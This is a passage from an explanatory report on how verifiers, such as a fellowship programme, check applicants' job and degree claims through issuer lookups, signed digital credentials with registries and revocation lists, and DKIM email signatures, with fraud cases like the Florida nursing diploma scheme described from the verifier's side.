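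It then sends HR the letter and asks, "Is this letter, including the salary of $82,000, the one your company sent?" HR can answer yes or no without revealing anything the applicant has not already disclosed. A general request for information about the applicant would be easier to refuse. A hurried employee might say yes without checking, so the fellowship can blank out the date on the copy it sends and ask HR to supply it.

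The fellowship records the number it called, where it found that number, the name and role of the person who answered, the exact question, the reply and the date. It should distinguish a "no" from a refusal to comment and from silence. In this case HR finds an offer of $62,000 and answers no. The fellowship still lets the applicant respond before it decides, because the company might have raised the offer in a later letter.

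HR might instead say only that the applicant has worked there as an engineer since March. Many employers confirm only dates and job title because they gain little by saying more and worry about a defamation claim or a complaint that they disclosed someone's pay. The answer supports the affiliation but doesn't confirm the extra $20,000 in the salary that the fellowship would match. A payroll report could confirm it if the company contributes to the database.

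Employers seldom confirm an offer that the applicant has not accepted. The applicant has no employee file or payroll record, so the staff who normally answer such questions have nothing to look up. The recruiter or hiring manager knows the terms but may regard them as confidential, and has no reason to help a rival recruit the same person. The best remedy is probably to have the issuer send the document directly, as Pollock recommends for transcripts. The applicant asks the recruiter to email the offer to the fellowship, and the fellowship confirms the recruiter's address by calling the company's main number. Sending a code to the applicant's work address would not help, because someone with only an offer doesn't have one.

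### Fake verification sites and spoofed replies

A forger who cannot change the issuer's record can try to stop the verifier from reaching it. A forged letter might carry a link or QR code to a page that imitates a verification service and confirms whatever the forger likes. *Addressing Fraudulent Applications and Enrollment Activity in Higher Education*, from the American Association of Collegiate Registrars and Admissions Officers (AACRAO), lists "spoofed credentialing services" among the warning signs.

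Genuine services can make this trick easier. CHSI lets verifiers recheck a report by scanning its QR code, but the QR code on a forged report could lead to any website. Verifiers can avoid this by typing in CHSI's address and entering the report's verification code there. The same applies to a link that an applicant sends to a shared DigiLocker record.

Inventing an entire issuer takes more effort, but forgers did it without AI. Axact, a Pakistani company, ran about 370 websites for fake institutions and reached at least 215,000 people, according to press and court records compiled by Accredify. Phoning one of these institutions might not have exposed the fraud, because its own staff could have answered. Looking for the institution in a list kept by the country's education authorities would have worked. No comparable list covers employers, because a business register shows that a company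 exists but not that it does the work it claims to do.

Spoofed replies work in a similar way. Any question sent to the Lehigh student's false principal would have received a helpful answer. Even a verifier who writes to the right address can be fooled, because an applicant who has signed a consent form knows a check is coming and could send a false reply from a lookalike domain before the real registrar answers. The verifier could prevent this by putting a reference number in the request and requiring it in the reply, as long as the applicant never sees the number.

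Pollock's rule about emailed replies needs tightening for the same reason. In 2003 it was sensible to accept an address that appeared on the institution's website. Websites are now so easy to clone that the verifier first has to establish that the site is real.

### When an honest applicant has no matching record

Lookups can also fail when the applicant is honest. The Clearinghouse says it may not confirm a degree immediately if the school has not yet awarded it, the degree predates electronic records, or the verifier entered something incorrectly, as well as when the applicant lied.

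Names cause many of these problems. Sichuan University's *Guide for Graduates on Academic Credentials Verification via the CHSI Platform* tells graduates to enter their name exactly as it appears on the certificate, and Peking University specifies the capitalization and word order for international students' names. The search could easily fail for a graduate who has changed their name after marrying, or who now spells a Chinese or Arabic name differently in English. Boston University's *External Verification Services* asks for any former names, and it would be sensible for every application form to do the same.

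Sometimes a search fails because the database is wrong. According to Binghamton University's *Employer degree verification (NSC)*, when an employer cannot find a graduate, the Clearinghouse tells the university, which corrects the data. Verification is harder when the issuer has closed. In the United States, a state agency or another college often takes over a closed college's student records, but a defunct start-up may leave nobody who can confirm that it employed someone.

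Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants invent a degree, and that the lookup confirms none of these degrees but also fails to confirm those of 8 per cent of the 980 honest applicants, or about 78 people. If the verifier rejected all 98 applicants with unconfirmed degrees, it would turn away roughly four honest people for each one who lied.

An unconfirmed result should therefore lead to a second enquiry, either with more details or directly to the registrar. Some of the Canadian applicants whose letters had no match later supplied letters that could be matched. The AACRAO brief warns that overly aggressive controls can discourage legitimate applicants, especially those with low incomes or those who are the first in their family to attend college. Its advice is about fraudulent enrolment, but a fellowship that treats every missing record as a lie could have the same effect.

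### The Florida nursing diplomas

Contacting the issuer independently offers no protection when the issuer itself is corrupt. Three nursing schools in South Florida sold more than 7,600 false diplomas, with matching transcripts, to people who had not done the training. The schools were real and accredited. Their documents let buyers sit the national nursing exam, and those who passed could obtain licences and jobs in various states, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Convictions*. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 more sentenced in nurse degree scheme* reports that officials estimated about 37 per cent of the buyers passed and found work, which would be about 2,800 people if each bought one diploma.

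A careful employer who found the Palm Beach School of Nursing in an official list, called its published number and asked for the registrar could have reached Gail Russ. A judge sentenced Russ to 78 months in prison for her part in a diploma fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Three defendants sentenced in fraudulent nursing diploma scheme*. Jurors found that she had sold 3,383 diplomas at $10,000 to $20,000 each, according to the Miami Herald's *Federal judge sends grandma, two others to prison*. If the employer had asked for an official transcript, the school would have sent a false one.

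Investigators learned of the scheme from an informant outside the schools. Attkisson (2026), in *Feds break up $250M nationwide scam that sold fake nursing diplomas*, quotes a federal agent who says a relative had asked to borrow about $16,000 from the informant to buy a diploma. Investigators then sent an undercover buyer with no healthcare background to one of the schools.

In September 2025 prosecutors announced charges against 12 more people, including owners and employees of other Florida nursing schools, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*. The office put the number of fake diplomas at about 7,300. These were probably in addition to the diplomas from the first three schools, since the second group of schools is different, although Accredify treats the figure as a revised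 count for the whole fraud. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty* (2026) reports another guilty plea in June 2026.

In a larger case in India, 36,024 of the 41,470 degrees from Manav Bharti University appear not to be genuine, according to a state education minister whom Accredify cites. If that is right, the university's own confirmation of a degree was worth very little.

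Supporters of lookups have several replies, the first being that a corrupt issuer also defeats the alternatives. Russ could have put a valid digital signature on every false diploma, and an issuer registry would have correctly linked the key to an accredited school. This is true, but it shows only that signing would have been no better.

A stronger reply is that such diplomas are expensive. The Florida ones cost at least 25 times as much as ordinary fakes had sold for on dark web marketplaces. Accredify says buyers paid more because the diplomas let them sit a licensing exam, which a home-made forgery could not have done. Few people would pay that much to strengthen a fellowship application. Price is less of a deterrent for job claims, because a manager may vouch for a friend for free. Asking HR as well as the manager helps, since the friend would then need a second person to lie.

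The most practical response is to ask someone who did not profit from the sale. Florida requires nursing programmes to devote at least half of their curriculum to hands-on clinical training, so a genuine graduate should have spent months in hospitals or clinics. An employer could ask a supervisor there, who would remember the student or have records of the placement. Similarly, a fellowship with doubts about the robotics company could speak to a customer or collaborator it had found independently.

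### Which of the four questions a lookup answers

Checking with the issuer is a better way to confirm that it made a statement than examining the document, provided that the verifier has reached the real issuer. It can also show whether the statement is still true. In one batch of about 500,000 Canadian acceptance letters, 1 per cent were for places that had since been cancelled, according to Accredify. A verifier who checked only authenticity would have accepted the letters for those cancelled places. The answer is only as current as the issuer's record, so a payroll entry from last week is better evidence that someone holds a job than an ORCID entry from three years ago.

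Checking that the issuer is genuine and honest requires evidence from elsewhere, such as an accreditation list or a former colleague. A lookup only partly confirms that the applicant is the person in the record. Matching a name and date of birth rules out most namesakes, but an impostor using a real graduate's details will also match.

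## Credentials that the issuer signs

Issuer lookup works only if the issuer, or a database it supplies, responds each time a verifier checks a claim. With a signed credential, the issuer instead signs its statement once, in advance, and gives the file to the person it describes. That person can then show it to any verifier that has the issuer's public key.

Supporters of this approach include the W3C, 1EdTech, the European Union and the Digital Credentials Consortium, a network of universities and colleges that writes free software for issuing and checking credentials. *Issuer Identity Registry Research Report* (Kitchens, Joy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main arguments for it. Software can do the whole check almost instantly, across borders and on any platform that follows the same standards. The holder can share the file without anyone's permission. The verifier doesn't contact the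 issuer about the holder, so the issuer can't track where people use their credentials.

A signed credential would let the fellowship in the running example confirm an applicant's job without waiting for HR to reply or risking the applicant's privacy with a careless phone call to their employer.

### One employment credential, from issue to acceptance

Suppose the robotics company issues signed credentials to its staff. When the applicant starts work on 2 March 2026, HR sends a link that opens the applicant's wallet, an app for storing credentials. The wallet creates a key pair and sends the public key to the company. The company's software puts that key in a file with the job details, signs the file and sends it to the wallet.

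The table shows the main fields in a common format called SD-JWT VC, with simplified values.

| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's web address | Identifies the issuer and helps the verifier find its public key |
| `vct` | Employment credential, version 1 | Identifies the type of credential, which fixes what the other fields mean |
| `iat` | 2 March 2026 | Date of issue |
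| `exp` | 1 March 2027 | Date after which verifiers should reject the credential |
| `status` | Entry 5,127 on the company's status list | Tells the verifier where to look for a revocation |
| `cnf` | Public key from the applicant's wallet | Holder binding |
| `_sd` | Four hashes | Stand in for the name, job title, start date and salary |
| Signature | A string of characters | Covers all the fields above |

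The four hashes allow selective disclosure, which means showing a verifier some details and withholding others. The company's software adds a long random string, called a salt, to each detail and hashes the two together. It signs only the hashes and sends the details and their salts to the wallet alongside the signed file. To reveal the salary, the wallet sends "62,000" with its salt. The fellowship hashes them and looks for the result among the four signed hashes. If the applicant changed the salary to $82,000, the new hash would match none of them.

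A landlord could receive the name, job title and start date from the same credential and see only a hash for the salary. The salt prevents the landlord from working out the salary from that hash. Without it, a laptop could hash every whole-dollar salary up to $500,000 in about a second and find the match.

Applicants can also use selective disclosure to hide something inconvenient. If the job were a six-month contract and the credential had a separate field for the end date, the applicant could leave that field out. The fellowship should therefore decide which details it needs and treat a presentation without them as incomplete.

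During the application, the fellowship's website asks the wallet for all four details, and the wallet shows the applicant the request. Once the applicant approves, the wallet sends the credential and signs a random number that the fellowship has just generated. Someone who had only copied the credential file could not produce this second signature, but the signature doesn't show who is holding the phone.

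The fellowship's software then gets the company's public key and uses it to check the signature. It also downloads the status list, on which the company records a 1 for each credential it has revoked and a 0 for each one it has not. Entry 5,127 is 0. The software downloads the whole list, so the company cannot see which entry it checks. Even a long list downloads quickly, since 131,072 entries at one bit each take only 16 kilobytes.

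Software can do everything so far in a few seconds. The fellowship still decides whether to accept the credential. If its policy required one issued within the past three months, it would ask this applicant for a newer one; otherwise, it matches $62,000.

These credentials are less private than they are usually described to be. If the fellowship fetches the key and the status list from the company's own website, the company can tell that somebody is checking one of its credentials. If only two people there hold them, the manager could guess whose it is. The fellowship's software can reduce this risk by fetching the lists of many issuers on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has applied from them.

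The wallet presents the same signed file each time, so a landlord and a fellowship program could also compare the files they received and discover that they had dealt with the same person. Issuers can prevent this by giving the wallet a batch of separately signed copies to use once each. Digital rights groups still warn that the safeguards for the EU's planned wallets are not ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

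### Why a shared format is not enough

The standards cover different parts of issuing and verifying credentials. W3C Verifiable Credentials 2.0 is a general model for describing an issuer, a subject and the claims the issuer makes about the subject. Open Badges 3.0, from 1EdTech, applies that model to achievements such as courses and degrees. SD-JWT VC is a separate format built around selective disclosure, and is one of the formats the EU wallets use. One OpenID protocol carries credentials from issuer to wallet, and another carries them from wallet to verifier.

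Systems that share one of these standards often cannot use each other's credentials. In education alone, Suzuki and Abe count at least four families of technology, combined into more than six separate silos. Two systems work together only if a verifier in one can get everything it needs to check a credential from the other and reach a decision. Suzuki and Abe describe three layers at which this can fail: signature, meaning and acceptance. They argue that comparing formats and algorithms side by side cannot explain these failures.

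To check a credential's signature, the verifier needs the issuer's public key. One system might publish its keys on the issuer's website while another puts them inside the credential. Software written for one arrangement may not find the key in the other, even if both follow the W3C model. Suzuki and Abe describe the European system as unusual because it specifies how information about issuers reaches the verifier. Other systems leave much of this to software developers.

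The second layer is meaning, which depends on a shared vocabulary. If one employer's "salary" field includes bonuses and another's doesn't, a fellowship could verify both signatures and still match the wrong amount. A detailed vocabulary would prevent this, but the verifier's software would have to fetch and process more definitions. The verifier could pay a service to interpret credentials, but it would then have to trust the service's interpretations.

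Acceptance is probably the hardest to fix, because it requires agreement about which issuers to believe. The EU publishes lists of approved organisations. In other systems, the verifier follows a chain of endorsements from a known authority, which vouches for a body that vouches for the issuer. An American fellowship programme could verify the signature on a Danish university's credential and understand every field, yet have no reason to accept the credential if the programme's software doesn't use the EU lists.

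Engineers have tried to solve the problem with profiles, documents that fix the choices a standard leaves open. One profile covers OpenID protocols and SD-JWT VC, settling many technical differences between wallets. But Suzuki and Abe point out that it explicitly leaves out how a verifier should come to trust an issuer.

### Who vouches for the issuer?

The main objection to signed credentials is that anyone can sign one. The applicant could write a credential that names the robotics company and gives a salary of $82,000, then sign it with a key they generated themselves, and the signature would be valid.

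Kitchens and colleagues accept this objection and treat it as the reason for their research. Earlier digital badges were hosted on a platform's website, and people relied on the platform to check that "ABC University" really was ABC University. A credential in a wallet isn't tied to a platform, so nobody may have checked who issued it, and the W3C standard doesn't specify how to do so.

Many issuers identify themselves with a decentralised identifier, or DID, a string of characters whose owner can prove control of it with a private key. The research concentrated on two kinds. A `did:web` identifier contains a web domain, and the verifier finds the public key in a file on that domain. This may be enough if the fellowship already knows the robotics company's real domain, but a forger can put a key on a lookalike domain just as easily. A `did:key` identifier contains the public key itself, so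 software can check the signature immediately, but the identifier doesn't show who owns the key.

An issuer registry records which organisation a key belongs to. Credential Engine, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of credentials, studied registries with the Digital Credentials Consortium from May 2024 to June 2025, with funding from Walmart. The team reviewed more than 35 specifications and chose OpenID Federation 1.0, which Italy, Sweden and Australia already used. It was an imperfect fit because it identifies organisations by web address and doesn't natively support DIDs. Each partner then built a working prototype.

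The prototypes work the same way. Each registry entry lists an issuer's DID, name, public keys, website and contact details. When the fellowship receives a credential, its software takes the DID from the file and queries the registry to check whether it belongs to a known organisation. The registry's owner signs the reply so that any tampering on the way can be detected.

The fellowship now has to trust the registry's owner, but this is a much smaller problem than establishing every employer's key itself. If its applicants come from 300 employers, it can examine one registry's rules once and rely on them for every employer listed, instead of establishing 300 keys. Kitchens and colleagues expect there to be many registries for different countries and sectors, and they leave verifiers to choose among them. They also recommend that registries publish clear operating rules, since software alone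 gives nobody a reason to believe an entry.

Credential Engine launched its own Issuer Identity Registry in June 2026. An organisation first submits its details and publishes them in Credential Engine's catalogue, then pays a one-time fee of $140. Staff check the details against authoritative sources. Finally, the organisation submits its DID and a signed message. The signature should show that the organisation controls the DID's private key and has not copied someone else's identifier.

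A listing therefore certifies that a named organisation controls a particular key. The registry doesn't check the contents of any credential, and the research behind it deliberately left out accreditation. A diploma mill that is a properly registered business could be listed under its real name. The fee would hardly deter a diploma mill, since the corrupt Florida nursing schools charged at least $10,000 per diploma.

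An applicant could also register a new company with a name similar to the robotics company's and apply for a listing for it. The registry entry would be accurate, so the fellowship would have to notice that the legal name or website listed there was not the robotics company's. It should check both against a source the applicant did not supply.

A missing listing is also weak evidence. The registry opened only six months ago, and a robotics company has had little reason to join a catalogue built mainly around education and training.

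Some researchers would keep the list of approved issuers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Frutuoso, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Bound Academic Credentials on Blockchain*, built such a system for universities. Many earlier blockchain systems stored only a hash of each certificate. The researchers object that anyone could add a hash, even without authority to issue degrees, and that the issuer could not correct or revoke a certificate. In their design, a university can issue a certificate only if it is on the list of accredited institutions and the student's own record authorises the university's key.

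This makes the list hard to alter secretly, but someone still has to decide which universities belong on it. An education ministry that can make that decision well could more simply publish a signed list on an ordinary website. A permanent ledger also conflicts with the European right to have personal data erased, so the system records only salted hashes of sensitive details on the ledger.

### Stolen keys, mistakes and late revocations

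Even with a good registry, a signed credential can mislead the fellowship. The most serious case is a stolen private key. A thief who copies the robotics company's key can sign a credential for anyone, and the registry will correctly list the key as the company's.

The status list would not expose such a forgery. It records which credentials the company has revoked, and the forger can write any entry number into the file. If the forger chooses 5,127, the fellowship finds a 0 and concludes that the credential is still valid. Only the company's record of issued credentials would show that entry 5,127 belongs to someone else.

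When a company discovers that its signing key has been stolen, it has to withdraw the key, which also invalidates the genuine credentials signed with it. Verifiers cannot keep accepting credentials dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate a forgery. The company has to reissue all the genuine ones under a new key. That might take a small company an afternoon, but a university would have to reach every graduate who holds one.

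How hard it is for a company to replace its signing key depends on the type of identifier. With `did:web`, the company replaces the key in the file on its website and keeps the same identifier. With `did:key`, a new key means a new identifier, so every registry that lists the company has to update its entry. But with `did:web`, anyone who takes over the domain can also replace the key. If a start-up closes and lets its domain lapse, a stranger could buy the domain and sign credentials as the start-up. A registry can limit the damage by removing organisations that have closed, if somebody reports the closure.

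An issuer can sign false credentials even if nobody has stolen its signing key. The Digital Credentials Consortium's software lets an institution issue credentials in batches from a spreadsheet, so one misaligned column could give a whole class the wrong degree, each with a valid signature. A manager with access to the issuing software could also create a false credential for a friend. The issuer can revoke a false credential once it finds out, and it can make such favours harder by requiring a second person to approve each credential.

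A credential that should be revoked can keep passing checks until the issuer updates the status list and the verifier downloads the new copy. If HR updates the list every Friday evening and the fellowship's software reuses each downloaded copy for 24 hours, an employee who resigns on Monday could still pass the check on Saturday afternoon. If HR forgets to update the entry, the employee could pass until the credential expires the following March. The same could happen with an offer the company has withdrawn.

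Short expiry dates are an easy safeguard against forgotten revocations. If the company issued a new credential every month with each payslip and forgot to revoke one, a verifier could wrongly accept it for a month at most. Degrees don't need short expiry dates because universities rarely withdraw them.

The fellowship also has to decide what to do when it cannot reach the status list. If its software treats a failed download as a pass, an applicant with a revoked credential could wait to submit it until the company's website goes down. It is safer to mark the result as unknown and try again the next day.

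Finally, an applicant might send a screenshot of the wallet instead of the credential. The screenshot might show the company's logo, a green tick and the word "Verified". An image model can draw all of these, and an image contains no signature to check. The fellowship needs the credential itself, and should check it with its own software or on a site it has found independently. The Digital Credentials Consortium runs a free verification site called VerifierPlus.

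### Wallets without employers

The EU plans to put signed credentials into general use by requiring every member state to offer its residents at least one digital identity wallet. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, published by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), explains that states have 24 months from 24 December 2024, when the first detailed rules took effect. The wallets will hold other credentials besides identity cards, and Help Net Security's *Europe’s digital identity wallet gets its first set of standards* reports that people will be able to share a single fact from them, such as their age or a diploma.

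In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet and that the other 24 would miss the deadline of 24 December 2026. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. Latvia expects to launch its wallet in the first half of 2027. The European Commission is still working on the requirements for certifying wallets.

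The two reports differ partly because a wallet that people can download may not yet be certified or complete. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by a company that sells wallet technology, covers 37 jurisdictions, ten of them outside the EU. On 26 October it listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. It lists Denmark's wallet as "Live / Pending" because the wallet can confirm age and identity but doesn't yet offer everything the EU requires. In May, according to RIA, three states had applied for official approval, and RIA expected them to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

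*Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the German wallet will launch on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners. Poland plans to add EU wallet functions to a government app that already has nearly 10 million users. Biometric Update reports that the Commission's first large testing event, in late 2025, included wallets from 11 member states.

None of these figures shows how many employers will issue wallet credentials. The deadline applies to governments, which can meet it even if no company has signed an offer letter. Ozols's list of documents for the Latvian wallet includes identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, but no proof of employment. Even if all 40 of Germany's launch partners issued job credentials to their employees, few fellowship applicants would work for one of them.

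Universities have more reason to issue signed credentials than employers do. Awarding degrees is a university's business, and a degree is worth more to graduates when others can check it easily. A company gains little by helping its staff prove their salary to a fellowship that may hire them away. Payroll providers may be more promising issuers, since they already hold employees' job titles and salaries, and a single provider could issue credentials for thousands of employers that agreed to it.

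Low adoption also limits how much signing can deter fraud. If one applicant in twenty can present a signed employment credential, the fellowship has to accept other evidence from the remaining nineteen, and someone with a forged PDF can claim to be one of them. The signed credential still saves time with the applicant who has one, but it doesn't help verify the others.

That changes for an individual employer once it issues signed credentials to all its staff. If the fellowship knows that the robotics company does so, it can reasonably ask why this applicant sent a PDF instead. A registry could show which employers issue credentials and when they started. The fellowship should still allow for applicants who have no suitable phone or don't want a wallet. Use of the EU wallets is voluntary, and declining one is not a sign of dishonesty.

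### If someone breaks a signature algorithm

All of these checks work only if nobody can produce a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so updating software that uses an affected algorithm would not remove them.

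The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures on credentials or only other uses of cryptography, such as keeping messages secret. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers.

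Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before, they had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting US government guidance to speed up the change, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Most signed credentials today use older algorithms based on elliptic curves. If someone broke the algorithm that the robotics company uses, they could sign as the company without stealing its private key. They could also backdate a forgery to 2019, since the date is just another field in the file.

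If the signature algorithm were broken, old credentials would be affected most. The signature on a genuine degree credential from 2024 would still pass the check, but so would the signature on a forgery made last week and dated 2024, so a verifier could not use the check to tell them apart. Every credential signed with that algorithm would lose most of its value as evidence, even if nobody had attacked its issuer.

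A genuine credential could recover that value if the holder could show that it existed before the break, when forging it was still impossible. A timestamp from an independent service would show this, as long as the service had signed it with an algorithm that remained unbroken. So would a hash of the credential stored on a public ledger before the break, which gives the simple blockchain systems an advantage that their critics overlook. The fellowship could rely on its own dated copy for applicants it had already checked.

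For everyone else, the issuer would have to use its records to sign the credentials again with a new algorithm. A university can do this because it keeps its degree records anyway, but former employees of a start-up that closed in 2025 would have to rely on payroll records or former colleagues.

To complete the migration, verifiers eventually have to reject the old signatures, which they cannot do fairly until issuers have had time to replace them. As long as the fellowship's software still accepts the broken algorithm, a forger can keep using it, even if the robotics company switched a year ago. Registries and status lists are also signed and need the same change. The smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so a credential that fits in a single QR code today might not fit after the switch.

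None of this is a good reason for a fellowship to refuse signed credentials now. Someone who wants to fake a job offer is unlikely to exploit a secret mathematical weakness when they can edit a PDF in minutes. The fellowship should ask its software supplier when the software will support the post-quantum standards, and keep dated copies of the credentials it accepts for as long as its privacy rules allow.

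### What a valid credential settles

A signed credential is best at showing whether the issuer made the statement. The robotics company's signature covers the exact salary, whereas a busy HR employee on the phone might confirm a letter without reading the figure. The signature is reliable only if the fellowship has the company's real public key and the company has kept its private key safe.

A status list, like a lookup, shows the fellowship only what the company last recorded, so the fellowship can't be certain the statement is still true.

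A registry can help establish that the issuer is a genuine organisation, but not that it is honest, so the fellowship needs the same outside evidence as it would for a lookup. The key in the wallet shows that the credential came from the device that received it. The fellowship still has to connect that device to the applicant to establish that the applicant is the person the credential describes.

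## Checking emails, screenshots and work accounts

Few employers issue digitally signed credentials to their staff, but nearly all send email, run a staff login system and have a secure website. These systems already use cryptography to keep impostors out, so a fellowship can sometimes use them to check a claim without waiting for HR to reply or for an employer to adopt a new standard.

Email is the most useful of these. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature that the sending domain adds to an email, covering the body and selected headers, such as the sender and date. A mid-2024 scan found DKIM keys at about 475,000 of the million most popular domains (Strotmann, *Emails*). About 659,000 of the top million are set up to receive mail (Berezin, 2026), so perhaps seven in ten domains that use email also sign it. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure,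 22.7 per cent of 5.5 million domains, but its list includes many minor sites and its scan tried only six common key names.

Small companies don't need an email expert to take part. Berezin reports that the share of these mail domains running their own server fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent in July 2026. Most of the others presumably rent email from a provider that can sign for them.

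### How DKIM works

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a signature as a way for the owner of a domain to claim "some responsibility" for a message. Suppose the robotics company's domain is `robotics.example`, and its recruiter emails the applicant an offer letter as a PDF attachment.

1. The company's mail server hashes the body of the message, including the attached PDF.
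2. The server chooses which headers to sign. It must include the From line, and it usually includes the recipient, date and subject.
3. It adds a new header containing the body hash, the list of signed headers, the signing domain and a selector, which is a short name for the key, such as `jan26`.
4. It hashes the listed headers together with the new one, signs the result with the company's private key and puts the signature in the new header.
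5. When the message arrives, the applicant's email provider reads the domain and selector. It then fetches the public key from DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, at `jan26._domainkey.robotics.example`.
6. The provider hashes the body it received and compares the result with the hash in the header. It then uses the public key to check the signature.

If the applicant changed the salary in the attached PDF, the body hash would no longer match, and they could not replace the hash in the header because the signature covers it.

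DKIM also allows a server to sign only the first part of an email's body, so someone could add text or an attachment after that part without invalidating the signature. The fellowship should reject a signature that doesn't cover the offer letter.

### Why the fellowship needs the original file

Steps 5 and 6 need only the message file and DNS, so anyone with the file can repeat the check months later. The fellowship can ask the applicant to download the original message and send it as an attachment. Gmail has a "Download original" button for this.

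The forwarded email in the running example is much weaker evidence. When the applicant pressed Forward, their mail program copied the recruiter's words into a new message, which the applicant could have edited before sending. The applicant's own provider then signed that message, so a DKIM check would pass but show only that the applicant's account had sent it. In the Retraction Watch case, the chemist offered a forwarded chain and a PDF and said the original was gone, so Retraction Watch had no original signature to check.

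A rule that automatically forwards all mail from one address to another usually leaves the message unchanged, so the original signature remains valid. Pasted text, a printout or a screenshot has no usable signature, because checking one requires the exact characters of the body and headers.

The fellowship needs to run the DKIM check itself. Receiving servers often add a line recording that DKIM passed, but this line is ordinary text that an applicant can type into a file. Free software can run the check in seconds.

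An applicant who submits an original message gives up some privacy. The file contains the whole body, including any earlier messages quoted below the offer, and deleting any of it breaks the signature. Cryptographers have built tools that prove a signed email contains a particular line while hiding the rest, but few fellowships could use them today.

### When an honest email fails

Once an organisation removes an old public key from DNS, nobody can repeat the DKIM check from DNS alone. M3AAWG's *Best Practices for Implementing DKIM To Avoid Key Length Vulnerability* (2012), from an industry group that fights email abuse, recommends changing keys at least twice a year, so a well-run company might have removed the key needed to verify last year's offer.

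An archive may still have the DKIM key for an old email. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of about a million keys that can verify old leaked emails. A fellowship that uses the archive has to trust its record of which domain published each key.

There is also a privacy dispute over old keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green has urged email providers to publish their expired private keys, so that someone who steals old messages cannot prove they are genuine. If a company did this, anyone could forge an email that appeared to date from when the company used the key, and a valid signature on an old offer would no longer show that the company had sent it.

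Software can break a signature by changing the message after it is sent. Mailing lists add footers, and security filters rewrite links or insert a warning that the email came from outside the organisation. Some mail programs rebuild a message when they export it. In each case the check fails just as it would for a forgery. According to DMARCguard's *DKIM2 Explained*, the IETF is drafting a successor to DKIM that adds a new signature at each step of delivery.

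The fellowship therefore can't conclude much about the applicant's honesty from a missing key or a failed check. It should ask the recruiter to send the offer directly to the fellowship.

### When a false email passes

According to an earlier IETF draft of the DKIM specification, a valid signature shows only that the signed content has not changed. DKIM authenticates a domain, not the person in the From line. A company's server would sign a message from a recruiter, an intern, or a criminal who had stolen the recruiter's password.

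The signing domain can also differ from the one in the From line. An applicant could put the recruiter's address in the From line and sign the message with a key for a domain the applicant owns, and the signature would be valid. Another standard, DMARC, addresses this by requiring the From domain to match the domain that passed either DKIM or SPF, as *Securing Enterprise Email Against Quantum Threats* (2026) explains. SPF checks which servers may send a domain's mail, but it depends on the live connection between two servers, so the fellowship cannot reliably repeat it from a saved file.

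A domain's owner decides what receiving servers should do with mail that fails DMARC, and many owners request no action. DMARCguard found that 84 per cent of American `.edu` domains had a DMARC record, but only 761 of 4,332 had a policy of rejecting failures. It attributes the low number to the difficulty of forwarding alumni email. A fellowship shouldn't assume that its spam filter would stop a message forged in a professor's name.

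A genuine company email can also carry a signature from a domain that isn't the company's. If the company never set up its own key, Google or Microsoft may sign its mail with one of their own domains, and recruitment software may do the same when it sends an offer. The fellowship can still establish which service sent the message, but it needs other evidence that the company was the customer who sent it.

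Lookalike domains defeat all of these checks, because the forger owns the domain and can set up DKIM and DMARC correctly. Free email accounts defeat them too. The former postdoc accused of opening an Outlook account in his supervisor's name would have had a valid Outlook signature on every letter he sent from it.

When the robotics company's email passes the signature check, the fellowship should compare the signing domain with the company's real one, found through an independent source. It should also confirm that the recruiter works there and that the original message went to the applicant's address. An applicant who already has a work account at the company could send a false offer from it, and the company's server would sign that too.

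### How strong are the keys?

Most DKIM keys use RSA, the scheme in the toy example where anyone could find the private key by factoring 55 into 5 and 11. A real key's length in bits is the length of the number an attacker would have to factor. A 1,024-bit number has 309 decimal digits.

Attackers have broken keys that were too short. In 2012 Zachary Harris, a mathematician in Florida, cracked Google's 512-bit key in 72 hours and used it to sign a fake email from one of Google's founders to the other, according to Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012). Strotmann reports that by the end of 2024 researchers could crack a key of that length on a rented server for about €8. Yahoo, Tuta and Mailfence all delivered the email that the researchers forged with the cracked key.

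Longer keys have since been broken. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), then factored an 896-bit number in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing. A scan by robin (2026), in *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, found 2,122 DKIM keys of 768 to 1,023 bits and 386 shorter ones. It also found 96 domains using keys from a faulty generator that Debian, a widely used operating system, shipped from 2006 to 2008. The generator could produce only 32,768 keys of each type on a given kind of computer, so a forger can try them all.

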